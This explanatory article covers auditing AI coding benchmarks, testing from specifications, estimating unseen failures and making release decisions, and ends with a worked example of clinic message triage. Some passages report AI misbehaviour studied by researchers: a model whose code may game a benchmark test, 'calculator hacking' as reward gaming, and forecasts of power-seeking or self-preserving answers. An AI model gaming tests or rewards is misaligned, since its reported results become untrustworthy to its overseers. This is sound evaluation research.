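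Another task, from the online book catalogue Open Library, required a program to count the notes it could not move because of a conflict. The official test contained exactly one conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answer reported one failure however many conflicts there were. A test with two conflicts would have caught this. Yao and colleagues do not claim that the model was gaming the test, because the task description could partly be read as allowing this behaviour.

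Such gaps are hard to find without looking at real answers. When TestJack wrote new tests using only the description, the official tests and the reference, it caught 13.4% of the wrong answers that the full audit had found on three of the benchmarks. Adding tests based on a few sampled answers for each task raised the share to 72.4%.

### When every answer fails the new test

A new test can also fail good answers if the task description is unclear. One DeepSWE task concerns Textual, a toolkit for building programs that run in a text window. Its log display normally scrolls down as new lines arrive. The task was to stop it from scrolling when the user has moved up to read older lines, and to add a flag called `is_following_end`. The description never defined the flag, which could sensibly mean two different things.

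| Automatic scrolling | View is at the end | Flag means "the view is at the end" | Flag means "the display will follow new lines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | True | True |
| On | No | False | False |
| Off | Yes | **True** | **False** |
| Off | No | False | False |

The two readings differ only in the third row. The official tests check the flag on a new display only with automatic scrolling on, so either reading passes. TestJack's new test opened an empty log with automatic scrolling off and required the flag to be false, as it is in the reference solution. All 30 accepted answers set it to true and failed.

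TestJack does not count these 30 answers as wrong. If the description states a requirement outright, every answer that breaks it is wrong. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack uses the models as a sample of readers and calculates

*ρ* = models whose accepted answers mostly fail the new test / all models with accepted answers.

TestJack classifies a task's description as unclear when *ρ* is above one half. Here *ρ* is 1. One more sentence, saying that the flag is true only when automatic scrolling is on and the view is at the end, would have made the description clear. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have an unclear description.

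The rule may attribute a failure to the description when the models are at fault. If they all omit something that a competent programmer would have inferred, *ρ* is still high. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that training could be a cause, because it rewards models for passing tests and so does little to encourage work that the tests don't check. Counting how many models omit something cannot distinguish an ambiguous instruction from a weakness the models share, so someone who knows the project has to decide which explanation is right.

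A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few answers per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. This cut the cost by 84.6%, from about $9 per answer, but the full audit had also rejected only 49.2% of the answers that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions. The cheaper version is useful for choosing which answers to examine, but its verdicts should not be used in a corrected score without further checks.

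### Working code that maintainers would reject

A code change can meet every requirement in the description and still be unusable. Open-source projects have maintainers who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to agents from early 2025, picked one attempt per task at random, and asked whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem: wrong or missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other weaknesses in the code. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood.

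A larger follow-up used SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

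METR does not take this as proof of a basic limit on what the agents can do. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models may do better.

On the same benchmark, TestJack found fault with only 7.6% of accepted answers. It tested a newer model, but much of the difference probably comes from how each review defined failure. TestJack checked whether the code did what the description required, while maintainers also care about whether they can read the code and look after it for years. The official tests may be adequate for checking whether a model can fix a described bug, but they are incomplete for deciding how much of a developer's work it can take over.

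### Tests that demand too much

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, whereas the earlier audits looked at answers that had passed. It found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder described the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

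The 59.4% comes from tasks that models kept failing, which are the most likely to have unfair tests, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have unfair tests. A sample chosen this way also reveals little about tests that accept wrong answers.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found similar problems, which *Separating signal from noise* traces to the source of the tasks. Developers write bug reports and changes for each other and sort out the details in discussion, so the description, the final code and the tests do not always match. The tests were written to check one particular change, not every possible solution. Suppose a description asks for an error when the user enters an impossible date, and the project's test looks for the exact words "Invalid date". An answer that reports "No such date" does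 what the description asks but fails the test.

A company that audits a benchmark on which its own models compete gains if people blame the tests for its models' failures, and it also decides which solutions count as correct. OpenAI's interests were mixed when it audited SWE-bench Verified, because it was finding fault with a benchmark it had published itself in 2024. An independent team could check the result by repeating the audit on randomly chosen tasks.

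The audit also casts doubt on an assumption in METR's follow-up. METR sent maintainers only the changes that had passed the tests and assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest. It thought this reasonable because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. If at least 82 tasks still have such tests, some of the failed changes may have been good enough to merge. That would make any merge rate for all the agents' attempts too low, but it would not affect the finding about changes that passed.

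Correcting a score therefore means checking failures as well as passes. In the TestJack study, GPT-5.6 Sol made 1,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, of which 805 passed and 195 failed. Removing the 61 passes that TestJack rejected lowers the score from 80.5% to 74.4%. But if 61 of the 195 failures, or 31%, were in fact correct, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the original score would be right by chance. OpenAI's figure does not show how many failures were correct, because an answer that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons.

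### Tests inherit the specification's omissions

Writing the tests from a good specification might avoid both faults. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much this helps and what happens when the specification has gaps.

Two Claude models each wrote eight small Python functions three times, from short requests that left some cases unstated. Hidden, hand-written checks showed that 30 of the 48 drafts had bugs, all of them the models' own mistakes. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models, then wrote tests without seeing the drafts, and the researchers varied what it was given.

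| What the test writer received | Buggy drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests allowed | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to list the function's behaviours first | 2 |
| The request, and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |
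| The list without its rules about invalid inputs | 6 |

One of the functions, `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, moves a number into a range. A typical draft returned `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which works as long as the limits are in order. If they are swapped, as in `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, it returns 10, but the specification requires an error whenever the lower limit is above the upper one. When given this rule, the test writer caught the bug in all six faulty drafts, compared with two when it was told only to test edge cases.

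Haeri and Ghelichi say that an incomplete specification does not fail "silently", because the remaining tests were all accurate and only the coverage of the missing rules was lost. But they detected that loss with the hidden checks. Without those checks, a developer would have seen 24 faulty programs pass accurate tests.

Tests written from the incomplete list also caught fewer bugs than tests written with no list. With the invalid-input rules removed, the test writer caught 6 bugs, compared with 18 when it had only the request and a reminder about edge cases. It wrote one test per rule, which left no tests for anything the rules did not mention. In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.6 first derived its own list of rules from each request. Tests based on that list caught 47% of the bugs, while tests written without a list caught all of them. For `clamp`, the derived list covered equal limits,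 which are harmless, but left out swapped ones. Anyone writing tests from a specification should therefore reserve some tests for cases the specification does not cover.

In that second experiment, the researchers ran the same model with the same reminder through a different service, and it caught all 30 bugs, compared with 18 in the main experiment. The advantage of the specification's full list over a simple reminder may therefore be smaller than the first table suggests.

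Test writers without a specification also made up requirements. On three trickier functions, tests written from the request and the reminder rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the full specification never did. One function converted a positive whole number into the letters of a spreadsheet column. All three test writers without the rules tried zero and assumed it should cause an error, though the specification didn't require one. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to focus on errors and boundaries while deriving its own rules, its tests caught every bug but again rejected correct code in 33% of cases. The model could identify edge cases, but it had to guess how the program should handle them.

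A rule in the specification does not guarantee a useful test either. One function split a list into pieces and had to reject any piece size below 1. The test writer tried a size of 0, which the draft code already rejected, and missed the bug at −1.

These were small, self-contained functions with deliberately vague requests. On 24 problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark with detailed descriptions, having the specification made no difference, and the two approaches caught 13 and 14 of 22 bugs.

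### Proofs inherit them too

A formal proof can have the same problem, even though it covers every possible input and a computer can check each step. The computer checks only that the proof establishes its statement, and the statement may leave out part of the task. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement that its output is always in ascending order, because the statement does not require the output to contain the original items.

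*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit in a project that looked for better algorithms by changing one assumption at a time. Language models first wrote 89 published algorithms as proofs with their assumptions stated. The program Lean checked the proofs, and another check confirmed that each proof accounted for every line of the algorithm's code. Neither check could show that the problem statement, which a language model had proposed, described what researchers in the field wanted. Sadalski and colleagues list this first among their limitations and say that a person must confirm the problem statement.

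Some requirements cannot go into the statement. Many of the 89 algorithms save memory by discarding part of what a language model has stored about the text it is reading. A proof can show that such an algorithm uses less memory, but not that the model's answers stay good, because nobody knows how to express that mathematically. Sadalski and colleagues had to test answer quality with benchmarks instead.

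Translating a problem into formal language can also lose part of it. *CriticLean* (2025) assembled 500 mathematical problems with Lean versions, half of them wrong. Lean accepted 200 of the wrong versions as well formed, but human reviewers found that they did not match the original problems. The errors included missing conditions. Several language models from 2025 scored above 80 at telling correct versions from wrong ones, so they can help a reviewer find suspicious statements but cannot replace the reviewer.

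### Benchmarks outside programming

Most benchmarks have no reference program to run, and many are meant to measure something vaguer than working code, such as reasoning or safety. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from chance.

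Their checklist has eight recommendations:

- define what the benchmark measures
- measure that and nothing else
- choose tasks that represent it
- state the limits of any reused data
- prepare for models having seen the questions in training
- compare models with proper statistics
- study the errors
- explain why the results support the claim

The second item is easy to violate. For example, a mathematics benchmark partly tests formatting if it marks a correct answer wrong because the model wrote "one half" instead of "0.5".

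### How to audit a benchmark

1. Write down the claim that the score is supposed to support, and list what the task needs for that claim. "Fixes the reported bug" and "produces changes that a project would merge" need different lists.
2. Pick tasks at random. For each one, mark which requirements the tests check, then go through the tests and mark anything they demand that the instructions neither state nor clearly imply.
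3. Run the tests on the reference solution, which should pass, and on the unchanged starting point. Tests that pass before anyone has done the work say nothing about whether an answer did it. Try a few deliberately bad answers as well, such as one that always returns the expected value from the test's only example.
4. Take a random sample of accepted answers and look for broken requirements. Confirm each fault with a new test that the reference solution passes. If the reference itself lacks something the task requires, no such test exists, and a person has to judge the answer against the instructions.
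5. Take a random sample of rejected answers and look for correct ones.
6. When most answers fail the same new test, reread the instructions before blaming the models, and ask someone who knows the subject what a competent person would have understood.
7. Give some accepted answers to the people who would have to use them.
8. Correct the score in both directions and publish the sample sizes. Someone whose own models do not appear in the ranking should do at least part of the checking.

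For step 8, let *p* be the share of answers that the benchmark accepted, *a* the share of sampled accepted answers that were wrong, and *b* the share of sampled rejected answers that were right. Then

corrected score = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose a benchmark accepts 60% of a model's answers. Reviewers check 100 accepted answers and find 20 wrong, then check 100 rejected answers and find 10 right. The corrected score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%, with a sampling margin of error of about five percentage points. If a second model scores 55% before correction, reviewers cannot tell which model is better until they check its answers in the same way.

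## Estimating what has not been seen and deciding on release

The checks described so far find gaps that someone can name or trigger. A model that passes them will still meet situations nobody thought of, and someone has to decide whether to release it.

### Known and unknown situations

The car industry approaches this by sorting driving situations into four areas. The scheme comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard for hazards caused by poor specification or poor performance rather than a broken part. *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the engineering-software company Ansys, describes how the sorting works.

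| | The car handles it safely | The car handles it dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| The developers know about it | Known and safe | Known and hazardous |
| The developers don't know about it | Unknown and safe | Unknown and hazardous |

Developers try to discover unknown situations and then make the hazardous ones safe. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, they must show that the car behaves safely in known situations and is unlikely enough to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

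"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. People who live on a street may be familiar with situations the developers have never thought of, and asking those residents is often cheaper than more testing. Developers can only estimate how often the remaining unknown situations will come up.

### Kinds seen only once

Suppose a team records 1,000 randomly chosen drives, sorts them by kind of situation, and finds that 60 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

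chance that the next drive is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / drives = 60 / 1,000 = 6%.

This is because any one of the 1,000 drives could have come last. It would then have been new to the team only if no other drive was of the same kind, which is true of 60 drives. The next drive should therefore have about a 60 in 1,000 chance of being new.

The two-reviewer method estimates how many entries are missing from a list, while Good–Turing estimates the share of future use that the missing kinds will make up. That 6% could be a few fairly common kinds or thousands of very rare ones.

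The estimate is reasonably precise on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error at about 0.62/*n*, so with 1,000 drives the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. The precision that can be guaranteed is much lower. A bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows an error of 16 points either way at 95% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 22%.

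Good–Turing assumes that the drives are independent and come from the same mix as future use. Its estimate also depends on how finely the team divides situations into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examined recordings from motion sensors worn by people doing 14 activities. Dividing these activities by the sensor's tilt and how vigorous the movement was produced 78 kinds and raised the estimated share of poorly covered situations. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. If the team keeps dividing, every observation eventually becomes unique and the estimate reaches 100%. A division is useful if it separates cases that the model should treat differently or might get wrong for different reasons.

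Testers usually want to keep going until the estimate is low enough, but if they check it every day and stop the first time it is, they will often stop when it is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary gambler. Suppose the testers want to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. In a simple version, the gambler starts with $1. Each test session without a new kind of failure adds 10% to the gambler's money, and each new kind takes away 90%. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, these bets don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The testers can therefore check after every session and stop when the gambler has $20. That takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and each new kind adds about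 24 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because most failures are new at first.

Li and colleagues tested the method on recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure began at about 15%, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. A version that used an imperfect automatic labeller for most of the labelling needed only 896 carefully checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

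Even 10% is a modest standard. The count also gives a badly named file the same weight as a deleted database, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how serious a failure is.

### Trials without a failure

If a model has never failed in testing, its failure rate may still be above zero. Let *p* be the true rate. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound at 95% confidence of

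*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If people then use the model a million times a day, the tests are compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that.

The rule assumes that each trial is a random, independent sample of real use and that the testers recognise every failure. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but tests only 30 prompts. If the developers change the model to fix a failure, the count should start again, because they are now testing a different model.

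In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this kind of reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
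| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

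Fleets are much larger now. Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, a company could drive the 161 million miles needed for good evidence about injuries in about a year and a half, but the 11 billion miles needed for deaths would still take more than a century. In either case, most of the evidence comes after the public has started using the cars, and the early miles count only if the software has not since changed in ways that affect safety.

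### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that looks harmless in one trial may produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

For each test request, they measure *p*, the chance that the answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

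*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

For many kinds of distribution, the share of requests that score above *ψ* should follow a simple pattern among the highest scores:

ln(share above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten riskiest test requests. They then extend the line to predict the risk of the worst request in a much larger set.

In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

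| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who saw one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method underestimated the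 risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test that accepted any answer containing a key word, the method correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. It also forecast fairly well which role descriptions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though these answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

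The largest forecast covered 1,000 times as many requests as the test set. A service that handles billions of requests would need a much longer extrapolation, and nobody has checked one against real use on that scale.

Other methods reduce the computing needed to measure a small probability. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful answer by how likely the real model is to produce it. They report estimating rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and devote more of the sampling to half-finished answers that seem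 to be heading towards harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too much computing. All these methods require someone to specify the harmful behaviour first.

### Where the estimates break down

Each estimate assumes that future use resembles the tests. If testers know how the two differ, they can correct for it. Li and colleagues do this by weighting failures. If a type of task makes up 10% of the tests and 30% of real use, each new failure on it counts three times. Weighting cannhelp with a task that is absent from the tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, and found that the result depended strongly on the source of the test prompts. Jones and colleagues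 drew their test and "deployment" requests from the same source, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be against attackers who change their approach.

All three methods can miss a problem when the categories are broad. If the team records "roadworks" as a single kind of situation, a lane closed by a police car won't count as new. With the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the overall failure rate, but a group that makes up 1% of the trials has only 30, so its own bound is about 10%. A forecast for one harmful behaviour also gives no information about another.

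The hardest case is when there are very many kinds of dangerous surprise, each very rare. Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this with two imaginary self-driving cars. Both meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The developers test each car for a billion miles, then fix every problem they have seen.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
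| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

A billion miles and about 1,000 repairs have hardly improved car B. Another billion would do about as little.

Good–Turing estimation can at least be used to distinguish the two cars. Almost every surprise car B met in testing was the only one of its kind, so its estimate stays near one new surprise per million miles. Car A met each kind about ten times, so its estimate is close to zero. Car B's estimate is correct, but the developers can't use it to reduce the risk. The rule of three doesn't help either, because car B will never drive far enough without a surprise. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation may fail without warning if the test set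 is too small to include any of the extreme cases.

Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and in his slides he puts a question mark after the idea that real roads are like this. One remedy may also work for many rare surprises. A car that slows down for any object it cannot identify is safer around thousands of objects, including ones its developers never imagined. If developers keep finding failures that occur only once, a general response like this will probably help more than fixing them one by one.

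### What developers use as evidence now

One of the most direct tests for a language model is to see how it responds in real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

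When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the rehearsal had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its estimates of the actual rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than simply assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The predicted rate was 1.7 in every 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the rehearsal and the real service, such as tools that behave differently.

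The researchers put the limit for detecting a new behaviour at about 0.003% of answers. At a million answers a day, a behaviour that occurs 30 times a day could go unnoticed. The method also needs an earlier product with similar users, though the researchers found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful forecasts. This matters for outside auditors and may help a company without a product of its own.

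Developers of cars and robots rely more on simulation and staged tests. Random driving is a poor way to study rare accidents because almost all of it is uneventful, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out. Testers can instead concentrate on dangerous conditions and weight the results by how often those conditions occur in practice, much as Angell and colleagues do with language models. To set the weights, testers need to know those frequencies.

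### Deciding what to do about each gap

The decision starts with a list of known gaps, with a final entry for what nobody has seen. For each gap, record how often it will come up, how often the model will fail when it does, how much harm a failure would cause, and the evidence for each figure. Then

expected failures per day = uses per day × share of uses that involve the gap × failure rate in those uses.

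If a model is used a million times a day, a gap that affects one use in 10,000 comes up about 100 times a day. If the model fails in 5% of those cases, it fails five times a day. A failure rate measured in 200 staged tests is more reliable than a guess, so the list of gaps should record whether each rate was measured or guessed.

Multiplying the probability of a failure by its harm is a good way to rank minor gaps, but it works badly for rare disasters because a small error in the probability greatly changes the answer. Rare disasters need a separate limit, which the people responsible should set before they see the test results.

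Companies often argue that a system is safe enough if it causes less harm than people do. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point. A good overall record can hide a danger to one group, as with Waymo and school buses, but withholding a safer system can also lead to deaths. It seems best to require both an overall improvement and limits on the risk to particular groups, and then look for a way to meet those limits without withholding the whole system. There are four main options.

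Extending the model means adding data, features or rules to close the gap. This is the best choice for a common problem that the developers understand, because it removes the problem and keeps the product useful. It fails when the repair breaks something else or covers only the cases the engineers saw, as happened with Waymo and construction zones. Extending the model also takes time, and the changed model needs new tests.

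Narrowing the domain is usually quicker, because a company can exclude a place, a time of day or a group of users today and find a better solution later. But someone or something has to detect cases that fall outside the limits. Koopman (2024) lists enforcing those limits among the jobs a human driver does, so without a driver the system has to do it. Enforcement can fail, as Waymo's weather restrictions did when a street flooded before the official warning. Companies also face pressure to widen the domain again before the evidence supports it.

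Handing cases to people works for situations that the model can recognise but not resolve. It fails if the model is confidently wrong and doesn't hand the case over, or if the person is distracted or gives a wrong answer. It also fails if too few people are available, as happened to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. Staffing has to match the busiest hour, and AI systems can all need help at once because they share the same weakness. Koopman illustrates this in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* with a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time.

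Withholding release is right when a failure could do severe and irreversible harm and nobody can put a credible limit on its likelihood. The model can still run in the background, where people compare its answers with what they do themselves. Meanwhile, people go without something that may be better than what they have, and waiting is useless if nobody is collecting the evidence that would show whether the model is safe to release.

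Some gaps will remain open because they are too small to justify further work. The list of gaps should name the person who accepted each one.

### The safety argument and its indicators

A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking a system is safe, which a long list of test results does not do. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, requires a safety case for self-driving vehicles.

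The writers start with a main claim, such as "these taxis are acceptably safe in Phoenix", and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. One might be "the taxis stay stopped for school buses", with 500 staged encounters as evidence. Next to each claim, they record reasons to doubt it. For example, the staged buses may all have been parked on straight roads. The team then runs more tests, narrows the claim, or leaves the doubt open for the person who decides on release.

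Recording doubts matters because a team that wants to release a product can usually find evidence for releasing it. But the team may record only the doubts it knows how to answer, so someone with no stake in the release should add others.

A safety case can be complete without showing that a system meets a fixed standard of safety. UL states that UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass or fail criteria, so two companies could follow it and accept very different risks. Its use may still grow. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous trucks to establish a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

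After release, UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Koopman's (2021) examples include how often a car comes too close to pedestrians, how often it fails to detect something, how often several sensors fail together, and how often maintenance staff make mistakes. Each indicator needs a limit. If the safety case claims that cars enter the space around pedestrians less than once in 10,000 miles, and they do it once in 2,000, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

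Near misses are useful because they happen more often than injuries. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 miles without an event to show that it occurs less than once in 10,000 miles, compared with 275 million miles for deaths. But near misses and deaths may have different causes, so few near misses do not guarantee few deaths, and companies need to track both.

### When to reopen the decision

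A release decision applies to a particular model and a particular use, and three kinds of event should reopen it.

- A software change, including one by a supplier. The team should rerun all the stress tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change.
- A new place or group of users. The team should compare the new conditions with the table of factors and repeat the estimates on data from the new setting.
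- A surprise in use, such as a new kind of failure, an indicator over its limit, or people using the model for something else. The team should ask what other cases share the same cause before it fixes the one it saw.

The company should decide in advance who can restrict or switch off the system during an investigation. Otherwise the system will probably keep running while people argue about whether to do so.

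### A worked decision

A hypothetical health group runs separate clinics for adults and children, and nurses sort the written messages that patients send. The adult clinics receive 2,000 messages a day, of which about 100 are urgent. The group wants a language model to do the sorting. Urgent messages would reach a nurse within 30 minutes, and routine ones could wait up to two days. The main danger is that the model marks an urgent message as routine.

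Stress tests and a review of 1,000 past messages from the adult clinics produce this list.

| Gap | How often | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in Spanish | 200 a day | The model missed 2 of 12 urgent ones | Hand to nurses |
| Messages with photographs | 100 a day | The model cannot read images | Hand to nurses |
| Long messages that mention the urgent problem last | 40 a day | The model missed 5 of 60 | Extend the model and test it on new examples |
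| Messages about children | Nearly all messages to the children's clinics | No examples in the tests | Narrow the domain by leaving out the children's clinics |
| Kinds of message not yet seen | About 60 a day | 30 kinds appeared once in 1,000 messages | Withhold release and run the model in the background |

The retrained model catches the urgent problem in all 300 new long messages. For the next 60 days, it sorts messages in the background while nurses keep sorting them as before. A doctor reviews every disagreement. The nurse and the model could both be wrong, so the doctor also checks the messages of every patient who goes to hospital within a week.

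In that time the model handles about 5,100 urgent messages and misses two. Both came from parents who used their own accounts to write about a sick child, so the model received messages about children's illnesses even though the children's clinics were left out. The clinics using the model add a rule that sends any message about another person to a nurse, which gives the nurses 50 more messages a day.

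The team cannot just remove the two failures from the results, because doing that would make any record look perfect. It runs the model for another 30 days with the new rule. The model misses none of about 2,500 urgent messages, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 / 2,500 = 0.12%, or about one missed message every ten days. The doctor's review shows that the nurses missed 20 of the 7,600 urgent messages in the two periods, about one every five days. The medical director accepts the risk on that basis.

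Staffing nearly prevents the release. Nurses now receive 350 messages in a ten-hour day, or 35 an hour, and one nurse can sort 60 an hour. But on Monday mornings the rate triples to 105 an hour. With one nurse, the queue would grow by 45 messages an hour, and after two hours a new message would wait 90 minutes. The director will approve the release only if two nurses work on Monday mornings.

The main entries in the safety case look like this.

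| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Indicator and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely marks an urgent message as routine | No misses in 2,500 urgent messages | The doctor may overlook a mistake that the nurse and the model share | Patients who go to hospital after a "routine" message: review each one, and stop the model if it made two mistakes in a month |
| Nurses see handed-over messages within 30 minutes | Two nurses can sort 120 an hour | An outbreak of flu could bring more | Longest wait: call in another nurse at 20 minutes |

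The clinics release the model. Four months later, its supplier offers a newer version with better scores on medical benchmarks. The clinics keep the old version in service and run the new one in the background for 30 days. The new version misses three urgent messages about medicines that the old one caught, so the clinics do not switch.
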